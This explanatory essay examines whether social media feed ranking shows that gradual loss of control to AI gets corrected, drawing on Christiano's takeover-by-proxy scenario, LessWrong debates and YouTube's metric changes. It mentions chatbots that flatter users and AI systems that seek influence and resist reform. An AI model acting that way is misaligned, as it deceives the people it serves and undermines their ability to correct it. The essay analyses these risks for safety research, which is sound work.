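# Optimistic and pessimistic lessons from social media for gradual loss of control to AI

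## What is an engagement-ranked feed, and what does it have to do with losing control to AI?

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) or a similar service. On the large platforms, the feed is produced by a recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. Most of the responses it predicts are engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Amazon and Netflix were using recommender systems by about 2000. Social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

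Critics blame engagement-ranked feeds for political hostility and poor mental health among teenagers. Nobody at the companies set out to cause either, and researchers still disagree about how much of it the feeds caused. The feeds interest people who study AI risk because they look like a small, early instance of gradual loss of control, in which people slowly lose the ability to steer society, without any single takeover, as more decisions pass to AI systems that each pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want. Ranking software already uses such stand-ins to decide much of what people read and watch. On an optimistic reading, its history shows that slow failures get noticed and corrected, while on a pessimistic reading, correction came too late, too weakly or not at all. Judging between these readings requires knowing what a ranking formula does, which is simpler than many people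 think.

### How a feed gets its order

Platforms keep some details secret, but the general method is public, and Narayanan finds that the similarities between platforms far outweigh the differences. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each one, combines those predictions into a weighted total, and sorts the posts by that total.

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain Facebook's feed through an invented user called Juan. Since he last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, and a Page he follows has posted an article on viewing the Milky Way. These become candidates for his feed, along with everything else his friends, Pages and Groups have posted since then. Each person has more than a thousand such items. Posts he has already seen can return to the pool if his friends have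 since started an interesting conversation under them. A small, fast model then cuts the pool to about 500. X (2026), in the notes that accompany its published code, describes a wider pool, which includes recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that a machine-learning model retrieves from the whole platform.

For each remaining post, trained models estimate the probability of every action the user might take. According to Narayanan, these estimates are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, including the chances that the user will like it, reply to it or block its author. Meta says the system behind Facebook's Feed includes more than 100 prediction models.

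The estimates often conflict. Juan may be more likely to like the running video and more likely to comment on the Milky Way article, and a feed has only one top position. The system therefore multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. The formula that X gives is

score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i)),

where P(action_i) is the predicted probability of action i. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them sinks. The system sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments for variety, such as marking down repeated posts by one author.

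Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, but people choose the weights, and no amount of click data can settle how much a comment should count relative to a like. X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature from its system, yet the weights remain. In 2023, a reply on Twitter counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, if the documentation discussed in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, is taken at face value. When X published its working weights in August 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported in the Russian trade press that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like. Kumari (2026), in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, adds that the company still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks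 its rules. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out, and outsiders seldom hear about it. Facebook's weights became public through leaked documents.

### Two posts and a survey

An invented example shows how much rides on the weights. Suppose that two posts compete for the top of a feed. One is thoughtful, and a reader has a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting. The other is provocative, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment, since people who do not care for a quarrel may still join it. Let a like be worth 1 and a comment 15. Then

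thoughtful post: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25

provocative post: 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 = 0.79

and the provocative post wins by more than three to one.

Suppose the platform also asks readers whether each post was worth their time, and 70% say yes to the thoughtful post and 30% to the provocative one. If the platform adds the share who say yes, multiplied by a weight s, to each post's sum, the scores become 0.25 + 0.7s and 0.79 + 0.3s. The thoughtful post leads only if 0.4s is greater than 0.54, so s must exceed 1.35.

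| | Thoughtful post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 5% |
| Score from likes and comments | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Share of readers who call it worth their time | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score with a survey weight of 1 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Score with a survey weight of 2 | 1.65 | 1.39 |

With a survey weight of 1, the company could truthfully say that it considers what readers find worthwhile, but these two posts would keep the same positions.

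The larger weight could also cost the company advertising revenue. For every thousand people who see the top position, the thoughtful post gets 100 likes and 10 comments, while the provocative one would have gotten 40 likes and 50 comments. With the thoughtful post on top, 400 more readers think their time was well spent, but there are 40 fewer comments. If comments bring people back to the app, fewer comments mean fewer visits and less advertising.

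Real probabilities are lower than these. According to Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of recommended posts. Dividing the chances of a like and a comment by ten doesn't change the order, but it lowers the critical survey weight to 0.135. The size of a survey weight is therefore meaningful only relative to the other terms.

Facebook has a term of this sort. Gupta (2021), a product director at the company, reports in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that it has asked users "Is this post worth your time?" since 2019 and uses the answers to arrange posts. It is less clear how heavily the answers count. Meta sorts its prediction models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable, and tends to use the top group most. The models are listed alphabetically within each group. Judging by where the alphabetical order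 restarts, the worth-your-time prediction seems to be in the middle group, below predictions of clicking, sharing and time spent viewing.

### Proxies and how they fail

Likes and comments are proxies, which are measurable quantities that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. Companies have a sound reason for relying on them. A platform may want revenue, contented users or even a healthier public debate, but Narayanan observes that none of these goals helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. A like or a click arrives at once, and the software gets a response, or the lack of one, for every post. The amount of data also matters. He quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained their model on completed watches instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

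An imperfect proxy can still be useful, but optimizing it too hard can make the thing we actually want worse, which is called proxy failure. When a comment is worth 1, the thoughtful post scores 0.11 and the provocative post scores 0.09. They tie when a comment is worth 1.5. If the platform gives comments more weight than that, the provocative post ranks first, and the share of readers who think the top post is worth their time drops from 70% to 30%. YouTube had this kind of failure when it ranked videos by clicks. Clickbait thumbnails spread, and in 2012 the company switched to ranking by watch time.

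Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such gaps result from training software on behaviour. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so the software mostly learns the reactions. More data of the same kind cannot close the gap, she argues, and a better predictor may widen it by optimizing for the wrong objective more effectively. She favours asking people directly what they want, but she also holds that some things, such as diversity in what a public knows and believes, require outright limits on optimization and cannot be handled by adding a term to the formula. Hers is a position paper with no new experiments.

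Facebook asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for guessing interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as a match were matches according to viewers. A model trained on the survey raised precision to 63.2%. In tests on more than ten million users, the new model, which gave well-matched videos a "modest boost", cut low survey ratings by 6.84% and also raised total engagement by 5.2%.

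Narayanan recounts a less successful attempt, in which Facebook surveyed users on which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote them. The model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. The Reels figures come from the company itself and measure how well a video suits its individual viewer, which is close to what a platform wants anyway. Demoting posts that are bad for the world was further from the company's interests. Lerman's doubts concern harms to whole societies, so the success with Reels does little to answer them.

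### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), centres his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* on proxy failure. He thinks catastrophe will probably not take the familiar form of a malicious machine seizing power by surprise. In the first part of the essay, ordinary optimization leads to catastrophe over time, without any AI system seeking influence for itself. The second part deals with systems that do seek influence.

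Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because success is quick and easy to measure. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because it gives no ready signal of success. Similarly, it is easier to measure reported crime and reported satisfaction than whether crime was prevented or people were helped to live well. Machine learning can search enormous numbers of strategies, which makes easily measured goals much easier to achieve but helps less with the others. As such methods spread through business and government, easily measured goals take priority and human deliberation about the future has less influence.

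People respond by constructing proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies stop tracking it. Companies deliver value as measured by profit, until the profit comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Christiano expects people to cope with this "for a while" by recognizing the problem, improving the proxy and forbidding the worst abuses. Then the system grows too complicated for anyone to fix by reasoning about it, and fixing it also comes to depend on trial and error, with its own easily measured target. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform. He expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will be getting richer for a time, informed people will disagree, and a state that slows down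 will fall behind its rivals.

Christiano predicts early success followed by failure, so a social media platform that noticed a harm and changed its formula is what his account leads one to expect at this stage. The optimist expects the same thing, so such a case does little to help choose between them. Because Christiano's account allows for early success, it is also hard to test until late. Trends would be better evidence than single cases. It would count against him if each repair came sooner and took less effort than the one before, and in his favour if repairs grew slower and met more resistance. If people could not manage even the early repairs, on simple systems, the outlook would be worse than his essay suggests, because he expects those repairs to succeed.

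Social media could illustrate the early stage of this story, in which proxies stop tracking what people care about and people patch them. Feed rankers are weak compared with the systems in the story. They find patterns in records of behaviour and, as Narayanan notes, have no common sense. Engineers can still read the formula and change a number in it, although Narayanan thinks they have very little control over the results, because so few adjustable numbers act on such a complicated mixture of software and people. The "bad for the world" episode hints at the later stage. Users' survey answers defined what was bad and a trained model applied that definition, but people chose how strong to make the model based on the number of app visits, so the repair itself depended on an easily measured target. This is only a hint, because those people knew what they were trading away and could have chosen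 otherwise.

### The four steps of correction

To correct a proxy, a society has to notice a harm, attribute it to its cause, repair the cause, and keep the repair in place, in that order. It may manage some of these steps and fail at others.

Problems are hard to notice when a company measures only the proxy. In the example, if the company looked at engagement, it would see a post with a score of 0.79 and a lively discussion, and consider it a success. It would learn about the dissatisfied readers only if it asked them.

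Even with more effort, a company cannot always trace the effects of its feed. Narayanan illustrates this with different reasons a person might give up an app. Dull recommendations show up in the engagement figures straight away. If the recommendations are absorbing but leave the user feeling bad after a couple of hours, the company can find out with an A/B test, in which it gives a changed feed to a random group of users and compares how often they return with a control group. If a user concludes after six months that the app has done her no lasting good, the problem is harder to detect, because most tests end sooner. (Facebook did once run a test long enough to learn that extra notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year.) If she leaves because of what the platform does to other people or to democracy, no such test will help. An A/B test assumes that each user's behaviour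 is independent of the others', but a harm to a whole society reaches both groups, as well as people who do not use the platform. A/B tests, the companies' preferred method, therefore cannot trace the harms that most resemble a loss of control over society.

To rank the thoughtful post above the provocative one in the example, the company has to raise the survey weight above 1.35 or lower the comment weight from 15 to below 1.5. Someone with the authority to make that change also has to accept its downsides. Keeping the fix in place is a separate task, because the rest of the formula keeps changing. Suppose the company chooses a survey weight of 1.5, so the thoughtful post leads by 1.30 to 1.24. A year later, another team with a target for conversations raises the comment weight from 15 to 20. The scores become 1.35 and 1.49, which puts the provocative post back on top even though the survey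 still runs and its weight hasn't changed.

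## What do the optimistic and pessimistic readings each claim?

The two readings disagree about how often a society gets through these four steps in time. An early version of the disagreement appeared in April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It began in the comments on *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work...* (2022), a post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Takeoff" means the transition from today's AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work people do.

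Shlegeris wrote that in a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was when he wrote, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research on preventing it. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a very big deal before AGI exists, many alignment problems show up in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry does a lot of work on them. Shlegeris advised worried researchers to look for the parts of the problem that industry would neglect. He expected some neglect because he feared that the people in charge of powerful systems would not be cautious enough in some ways or would fail to plan ahead.

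### The optimistic reading

In the comments, Shlegeris argued that most machine learning researchers agree that Facebook's feed optimizes for clicks in a way that makes people somewhat unhappy. He said they believe this largely because they use Facebook themselves, and that people will also notice slight misalignment in fairly smart AI systems as they spend more time with them.

His comment is about noticing, and getting from there to correction takes several more premises. In full, the optimistic reading runs as follows.

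1. People who use a system can tell when it pursues the wrong thing.
2. They can trace the trouble to the system and not only to society at large.
3. Their unhappiness costs the company money or brings in the law, so someone repairs the system.
4. The pressure that produced the repair also keeps it in place.
5. More capable AI will arrive gradually, so its failures will first appear in weaker systems that people can repair in the same way.

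Conclusion: people will probably correct slow failures of AI before those failures cost them control.

Shlegeris argued only that people will notice and that, if takeoff is slow, problems will show up early. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made one of the better arguments that companies will act on what people notice, while disagreeing with him.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth thought Shlegeris should have carried his argument a few steps further. If a feed is optimized for clicks and its users dislike it, the company soon moves to a metric that relies less on clicks, because unhappy customers are bad for business. Wentworth recalled Facebook doing this. If the feed then shows people only opinions they already hold, each user likes what she sees, so the company has less reason to change anything. But other people can still see that the echo chamber is bad for her, and they press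 the company to act. Wentworth thought this had happened too. He was more worried about harms that nobody notices, or that people notice but don't connect to the feed.

| Who can see the harm | Wentworth's example | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | A feed that chases clicks | The company soon changes its metric |
| Other people | An echo chamber that its members enjoy | The company changes under public pressure |
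| Nobody, or nobody who connects it to the feed | None | The harm persists |

Companies therefore have a reason to keep adjusting a system only until its problems stop being visible. Wentworth also expected these fixes to create subtler problems. He said Facebook responded to misinformation by promoting an official account of events that was itself often wrong, and few people could catch the errors because most official sources shared them. If most people ended up in one large echo chamber, the harm would be no smaller, but fewer people would be outside it to point it out.

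Wentworth generalizes the point in his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks humanity probably survives if this method works for AI alignment, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which the method fails. He wants researchers to concentrate on those worlds. He and Shlegeris agree that repeated repair works on problems people can see, and that researchers should look for problems the ordinary process will miss. They disagree about how much of the danger comes from the latter.

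### Can anyone test a claim about unseen harms?

Wentworth concedes that companies came under pressure to fix clickbait and echo chambers, two of the most common complaints about feeds. He may have conceded too much, since pressure on a company does not guarantee an adequate fix. Everyone involved could see the harm in the posts that Facebook's users called "bad for the world", and the company still settled for a weaker fix.

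He also admits that he has no example of an unnoticed harm, and says nobody should expect one, because a widely recognized example would no longer be unnoticed. That is true by definition, but it means the lack of examples is not evidence either way, since we would also find none if hidden harms did not exist. His argument shows that a good record on known harms cannot rule out hidden ones, but not that hidden harms exist or are serious.

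Suppose, for illustration, that a feed causes ten harms, and that people can see six of them and the company repairs all six. An optimist who counts successful repairs would see a perfect record, but that count leaves out the four hidden harms that remain. Now suppose that each repair has a one in three chance of creating a new hidden harm. The six repairs then create two on average, leaving six harms instead of the original ten. The total would stay at ten only if each repair created one new harm on average. If repairs create fewer, the pessimist has to show that the hidden harms are worse than the visible ones, which Wentworth's example of official misinformation does not establish.

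The late discovery of an old harm is one kind of evidence that could still bear on the question, because it shows that the harm was hidden for a while. Facebook's year-long test of extra notifications is a small example, since a test of ordinary length would have missed the eventual drop in engagement. Facebook watches engagement more closely than anything else, so an effect on something it doesn't measure could go unnoticed for much longer. An optimist can answer that the company did run the test and did find the drop.

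Researchers could also estimate how many harms they have missed. Ecologists do something similar when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two separate searches for a feed's harms, such as a review of user complaints and an independent audit, could play the part of the two catches:

total harms ≈ (harms found by first search × harms found by second search) / harms found by both

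If the complaints reveal 20 harms, the audit reveals 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The two searches found 23 of these, so about two are missing. If only three harms appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 100, and about 68 are missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all harms are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches would tend to find the obvious harms, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A high estimate would therefore support Wentworth, but a low one would be reassuring only about harms that somebody is able to look for.

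His claim about patches is the easiest to test. After a platform patches one harm, researchers can measure whether outcomes the patch did not target got worse. If those outcomes usually stay level or improve, that is evidence against his claim.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a reason why the people affected might miss a harm. An AI system may influence each person only slightly but shift what a society thinks on average because it influences so many people at once. No user would notice anything to complain about, but the harm may still be large enough for a company to measure if it surveys millions of people in an experiment and compares the averages. The experiment would catch only part of the shift, since some of it would reach the control group too. This kind of harm falls between Wentworth's echo chamber and a harm that nobody could ever find.

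Another commenter in the 2022 thread asked Wentworth whether he was just pointing out that unknown problems exist. The commenter thought that preventing a takeover might be easier than fixing social media, because it is easier to define an action that nearly everyone would hate than a public debate that works well. That is a fair reason not to treat social media as a guide to every AI risk, but it is less reassuring about gradual loss of control, which would look more like a badly working public debate than a single act that everyone rejects.

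### Harms that people notice but do not agree on

The pessimistic reading can hold even when harms are visible. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same thread that consensus can take decades. Many people may blame the right cause while others reasonably doubt it, as Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts the case against social media feeds. Meanwhile, a company that would lose money by fixing the harm can point to that doubt and wait.

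Byrnes's point is easier to check than Wentworth's, because historians can date when evidence of a harm first appeared and when most experts accepted it. But a long dispute is not necessarily a failure of correction. Researchers may argue for decades about an effect because it is tiny or does not exist. To use social media feeds as evidence, the pessimist has to show either that the feeds did harm or that people would have taken just as long to agree if they had.

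Other pessimists think the main obstacle is power. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argue this in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024). They name five attributes that made social media harmful and that AI shares.

- **Advertising.** Platforms that live on advertising put engagement first. AI companies will feel pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where a user may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a paid one.
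- **Surveillance.** Advertisers pay more to reach people whom a platform knows well. A personal AI assistant needs to know almost everything about its user to be any good.
- **Virality.** Platforms gain from showing people what they will click on and share, which is often outrageous. Generative AI makes such material cheaper to produce and can simulate thousands of people who appear to agree with it.
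- **Lock-in.** Users cannot easily take their friends, photos and posts to a rival platform. An assistant that has learned a person's habits would be hard to replace, and harder still if she thinks of it as a friend.
- **Monopolization.** A few firms come to dominate and use their wealth to block laws that would limit their power.

Sanders and Schneier do not regard any of these as intrinsically evil. They argue that Americans have heard for years about social media's effects on children, politics and privacy, yet Congress has left it largely unregulated. In their account, virality and advertising cause the harm, and lock-in and monopolization let it continue even after people know about it.

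They are pessimistic about social media's record but say it is "not too late" for AI. They recommend limits on which products may use AI, disclosure of training data, penalties for companies that break the rules, stronger antitrust enforcement and publicly owned AI tools. Some of the parallels between social media and AI are looser than others. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to chase attention, and one that sells to businesses has little use for virality. Lock-in carries over more easily because it does not depend on how a company earns its money.

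*Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, December 2025) was more urgent in tone. It describes a choice facing each of four groups, and Sanders and Schneier believe people got these choices wrong with social media. The executive and the courts must decide how existing law applies when a machine does the work, as when Air Canada had to honour a promise made by its customer service AI. Congress must decide whether to protect privacy and let people move their data from one AI service to another. The states could tax AI companies to pay for job training, schools and health services. Users can choose alternatives such as Apertus, Switzerland's public AI model. Sanders and Schneier write that people have to make these choices before a "consolidation of power" makes it too late.

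Put together, these arguments make up the pessimistic reading.

1. Companies mostly repair the harms that users or critics can see, that people trace to the product, and that are cheap to repair.
2. Other harms go unnoticed or get blamed on something else, and repairs to the visible ones may add to them.
3. When people do notice a harm, they may take decades to agree on its cause.
4. In the meantime, users, companies and politicians come to depend on the system, and its owners grow powerful enough to block a repair.
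5. More capable AI will enter more parts of life than social media did, so people will depend on it more.

Conclusion: correction of slow AI failures will probably come too late, too weakly or not at all.

The pessimistic reading does not need all of its premises to hold. Someone who rejects the claim about hidden harms can still reach the conclusion through slow agreement and growing dependence, so the full reading is harder to refute than the part Wentworth defended.

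### The optimistic case outside the forums

The fullest optimistic case comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can manage AI with the kinds of tools they have used on earlier powerful technologies. They note that companies have often competed by skimping on safety, as in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries. Consumers could not easily judge the safety of products, nor workers the safety of workplaces, so companies saved money and let others bear the risk. Once regulation makes companies bear the costs of unsafe practices themselves, they stop competing this way. Governments can do this through standards and inspections, liability for damage, or labels that tell buyers what they are getting.

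They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety results and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause the commercial success, and that regulators played a small but useful role because they could always revoke a licence. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which the essay also calls aggressive, had faced only lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote it.

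Their counterexample is social media, whose recommendation algorithms they describe as a kind of AI. Its makers arguably neglected safety, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons why transport is different. First, people can usually tell after a crash whether the vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas harms from a feed are extremely hard to attribute and the research remains in dispute. Second, societies have had more than a century to work out what to expect of transport companies, and in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

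The most careful optimists about AI therefore do not base their optimism on social media. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media feeds. That leaves open which group matters most for gradual loss of control, though the problem seems closer to the feeds. A crash happens at a particular time and place and involves a particular manufacturer, but when thousands of organisations each hand a few more decisions to software, there may be no single event to investigate. The optimists' historical examples also include mining, whose race they place in both the 19th and early 20th centuries, so regulation may end such races dependably and still take a long time.

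Their answer is to prepare for harms that nobody can predict. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not materialize. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, by funding research, requiring companies to report failures and protecting whistleblowers. Measures like these would help people notice harms and trace them to their causes, the steps that were hardest with social media. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, a reluctance that a pessimist would expect.

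AI companies make their own optimistic case, which resembles Shlegeris's slow takeoff. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing its products, but that does not make the argument wrong. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Social media is a harder problem for the argument, because feeds also arrived gradually, while the stakes seemed low, and that time did not by itself produce agreement about their effects.

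*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, disputes the policy lesson. It argues that early regulation of social media would have helped only if people had agreed on what they wanted, and they still do not. Some want platforms to remove more controversial posts and others want them to remove fewer. Laws can also cause harm, as when rules against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. ITIF says companies have improved their content moderation and child safety because of their mistakes, but it gives no measurements of the improvement.

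If people cannot agree on how to fix social media after twenty years of experience with it, that is a serious objection to anyone who thinks the right law was obvious at the start. But a pessimist can cite the same disagreement, over a technology that half the world uses, as evidence that societies are too slow to correct their mistakes in time.

### A condition both sides can accept

Much of the disagreement comes down to timing. Correction succeeds if people notice a harm, trace it to its cause and repair the cause in less time than it takes for dependence to block the repair. Dependence here means a state in which removing or changing a system costs its users, owners or regulators so much that they resist doing it. With every period in years, and the clock starting when the harm starts, the condition is

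T(notice) + T(attribute) + T(repair) < T(dependence).

Suppose people take two years to notice a harm, five more to agree on its cause, and two more to pass and enforce a law, for a total of nine years. If dependence takes twelve years to set in, the law takes effect three years earlier. If people adopt the technology twice as fast, dependence sets in after six years and the law is three years late. Faster legislation alone would not be enough, because noticing the harm and agreeing on its cause already take seven years. People would also have to notice or agree sooner, or act before they agreed.

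Each argument is about a different part of this inequality. Wentworth's hidden harms go unnoticed indefinitely, so for them the condition always fails. Byrnes thinks attribution can take decades. Sanders and Schneier expect powerful companies to slow repair and lock-in to speed up dependence, so they want governments to make it easier for users to switch. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence to speed up attribution, and they name the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch. OpenAI is counting on gradual release to let people start learning while dependence is still low.

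The inequality is a simplification in two ways. Dependence grows gradually and has no exact date, so in practice the question is whether the people with authority to make a repair are still willing to accept the sacrifices it requires. Keeping a repair in place also takes continued effort. If someone undoes it, people have to notice and repair the harm again, probably when they depend on the system more.

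Outsiders cannot observe all of these periods, but they can measure the response lag, the time from a harm's first documented appearance to a remedy that binds the company. The lag understates how long correction took because it leaves out any time the harm went on before anyone documented it. The two readings make different predictions at each step.

| Step | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
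|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Users, employees and researchers spot most serious harms within a few years, often through ordinary use | People spot what annoys users and miss what affects everyone slightly, and deliberate searches keep finding old harms that nobody reported |
| Attribution | Experts converge on a cause, and do so faster when companies share data | Experts still disagree after a decade or more, and companies cite the disagreement as a reason to wait |
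| Repair | Companies change their systems under pressure or under law, and each response lag is shorter than the last | Companies make the repairs that cost them little, weaken or refuse the others, and response lags stay long or grow |
| Keeping the repair | Repairs survive changes of owner, strategy and formula, and do not make other outcomes worse | Repairs lapse when public attention moves on, or the harm returns in a form that nobody measures |
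| Dependence | When experts agree on a cause, users can still leave and governments can still act | By the time experts agree, users cannot easily leave, and companies and politicians have too much to lose |

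## When platforms changed what their feeds optimized, did it help and did it last?

The optimistic and pessimistic readings make their clearest predictions about whether platforms can fix their feeds and whether the fixes last. YouTube and Facebook have each changed what their feeds optimize several times, so there are enough cases to check both predictions. Most of the figures come from the companies, either through blog posts or through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Both kinds of source may be skewed, because companies tend to publish their successes and employees who lost an argument often write the internal memos.

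### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to get clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the system, described the problem with this on the YouTube blog in 2021. In his example, a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail advertise them, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. The system counts every click as a success, although the viewer has not yet seen any tennis.

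Goodrow says YouTube understood this in 2011. In 2012 it switched to optimizing for watch time and told video makers that it would count the whole viewing session, not only the next video. Views immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose at once and, according to the company, kept rising. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, cites YouTube's report that retention, meaning whether people choose to come back, also rose in the long term.

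This is a good case for the optimistic reading. People at YouTube noticed a failure, traced it to the metric and replaced the metric within about a year, accepting a large fall in their most visible number. But they gave up little else. In the same announcement, YouTube pointed out that longer viewing would give video makers more opportunities to earn revenue, and YouTube takes a share of that revenue.

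### Asking viewers what they value

Watch time also includes time people spend on videos they don't value. Goodrow says he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to a spokeswoman quoted in Fortune (2019). To find out what viewers value, the company asks them to rate some of the videos they watch from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so it trains a model to predict everyone's ratings and checks the predictions against some real answers kept out of the training data.

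Switching from clicks to watch time replaced one measure of behaviour with another. Surveys differ because they let viewers say they disliked a video they watched. If someone finishes a forty-minute video and gives it two stars, watch time alone would have misled the company about her opinion of it.

The company still ranks videos by predicting her answer, however, and such predictions are rough. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used models of this kind, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That means its model accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Predictions this weak can still shift the average quality of what millions of people see, but a prediction for one viewer and one video is close to a guess. Goodrow doesn't report how much the surveys changed what YouTube recommends.

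Surveys also miss harms that viewers do not feel. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news, science and health, YouTube therefore adds scores from human evaluators, who follow public guidelines. A feed can be ranked by what users do, what they say they value, and what somebody else thinks is good for them or for others. The last is the most contentious, and YouTube's best-documented fix relied on it.

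### The 2019 demotion of borderline videos

YouTube had already tried this on a small scale in 2015, when it noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to rank them lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001. People could still find the videos by searching or subscribing. In December the company reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that, after more than 30 changes, watch time on such videos had fallen by 70% on average.

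The 70% figure covers only viewing in the United States that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. According to a footnote, the company compared 28 days in September and October 2019 with the level in January, when it began to act.

Outside researchers checked part of this. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected the "watch next" recommendations that followed the newest videos of about a thousand popular news and information channels. They did this daily from October 2018 to February 2020, for a total of more than eight million recommendations. They trained a classifier on transcripts, titles and comments to identify conspiracy videos. On 340 videos they had labelled by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones.

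They estimated that conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at the peak in late 2018 and about 3% at the low point in June 2019, and they judged YouTube's claims "mostly consistent" with this. But a recommendation beside a popular video reaches more people, so they also weighted each one by the views of the video it accompanied. The weighted share reached its low point in May 2019 and then rose steadily, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the January 2019 announcement.

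Two details in the study make the 70% fall harder to interpret. Conspiracy videos boomed at the end of 2018, so a comparison from January 2019 starts near a peak, and some of the fall might have happened without YouTube's changes. The researchers also collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos.

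Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations on the three subjects YouTube named in its announcement. Other conspiracy theories, such as claims that climate change is a hoax or that NASA hides its contact with aliens, still appeared regularly. The researchers suspect that the company watches well-publicized topics more closely, which would fit the pessimistic claim that companies mostly fix what their critics can see.

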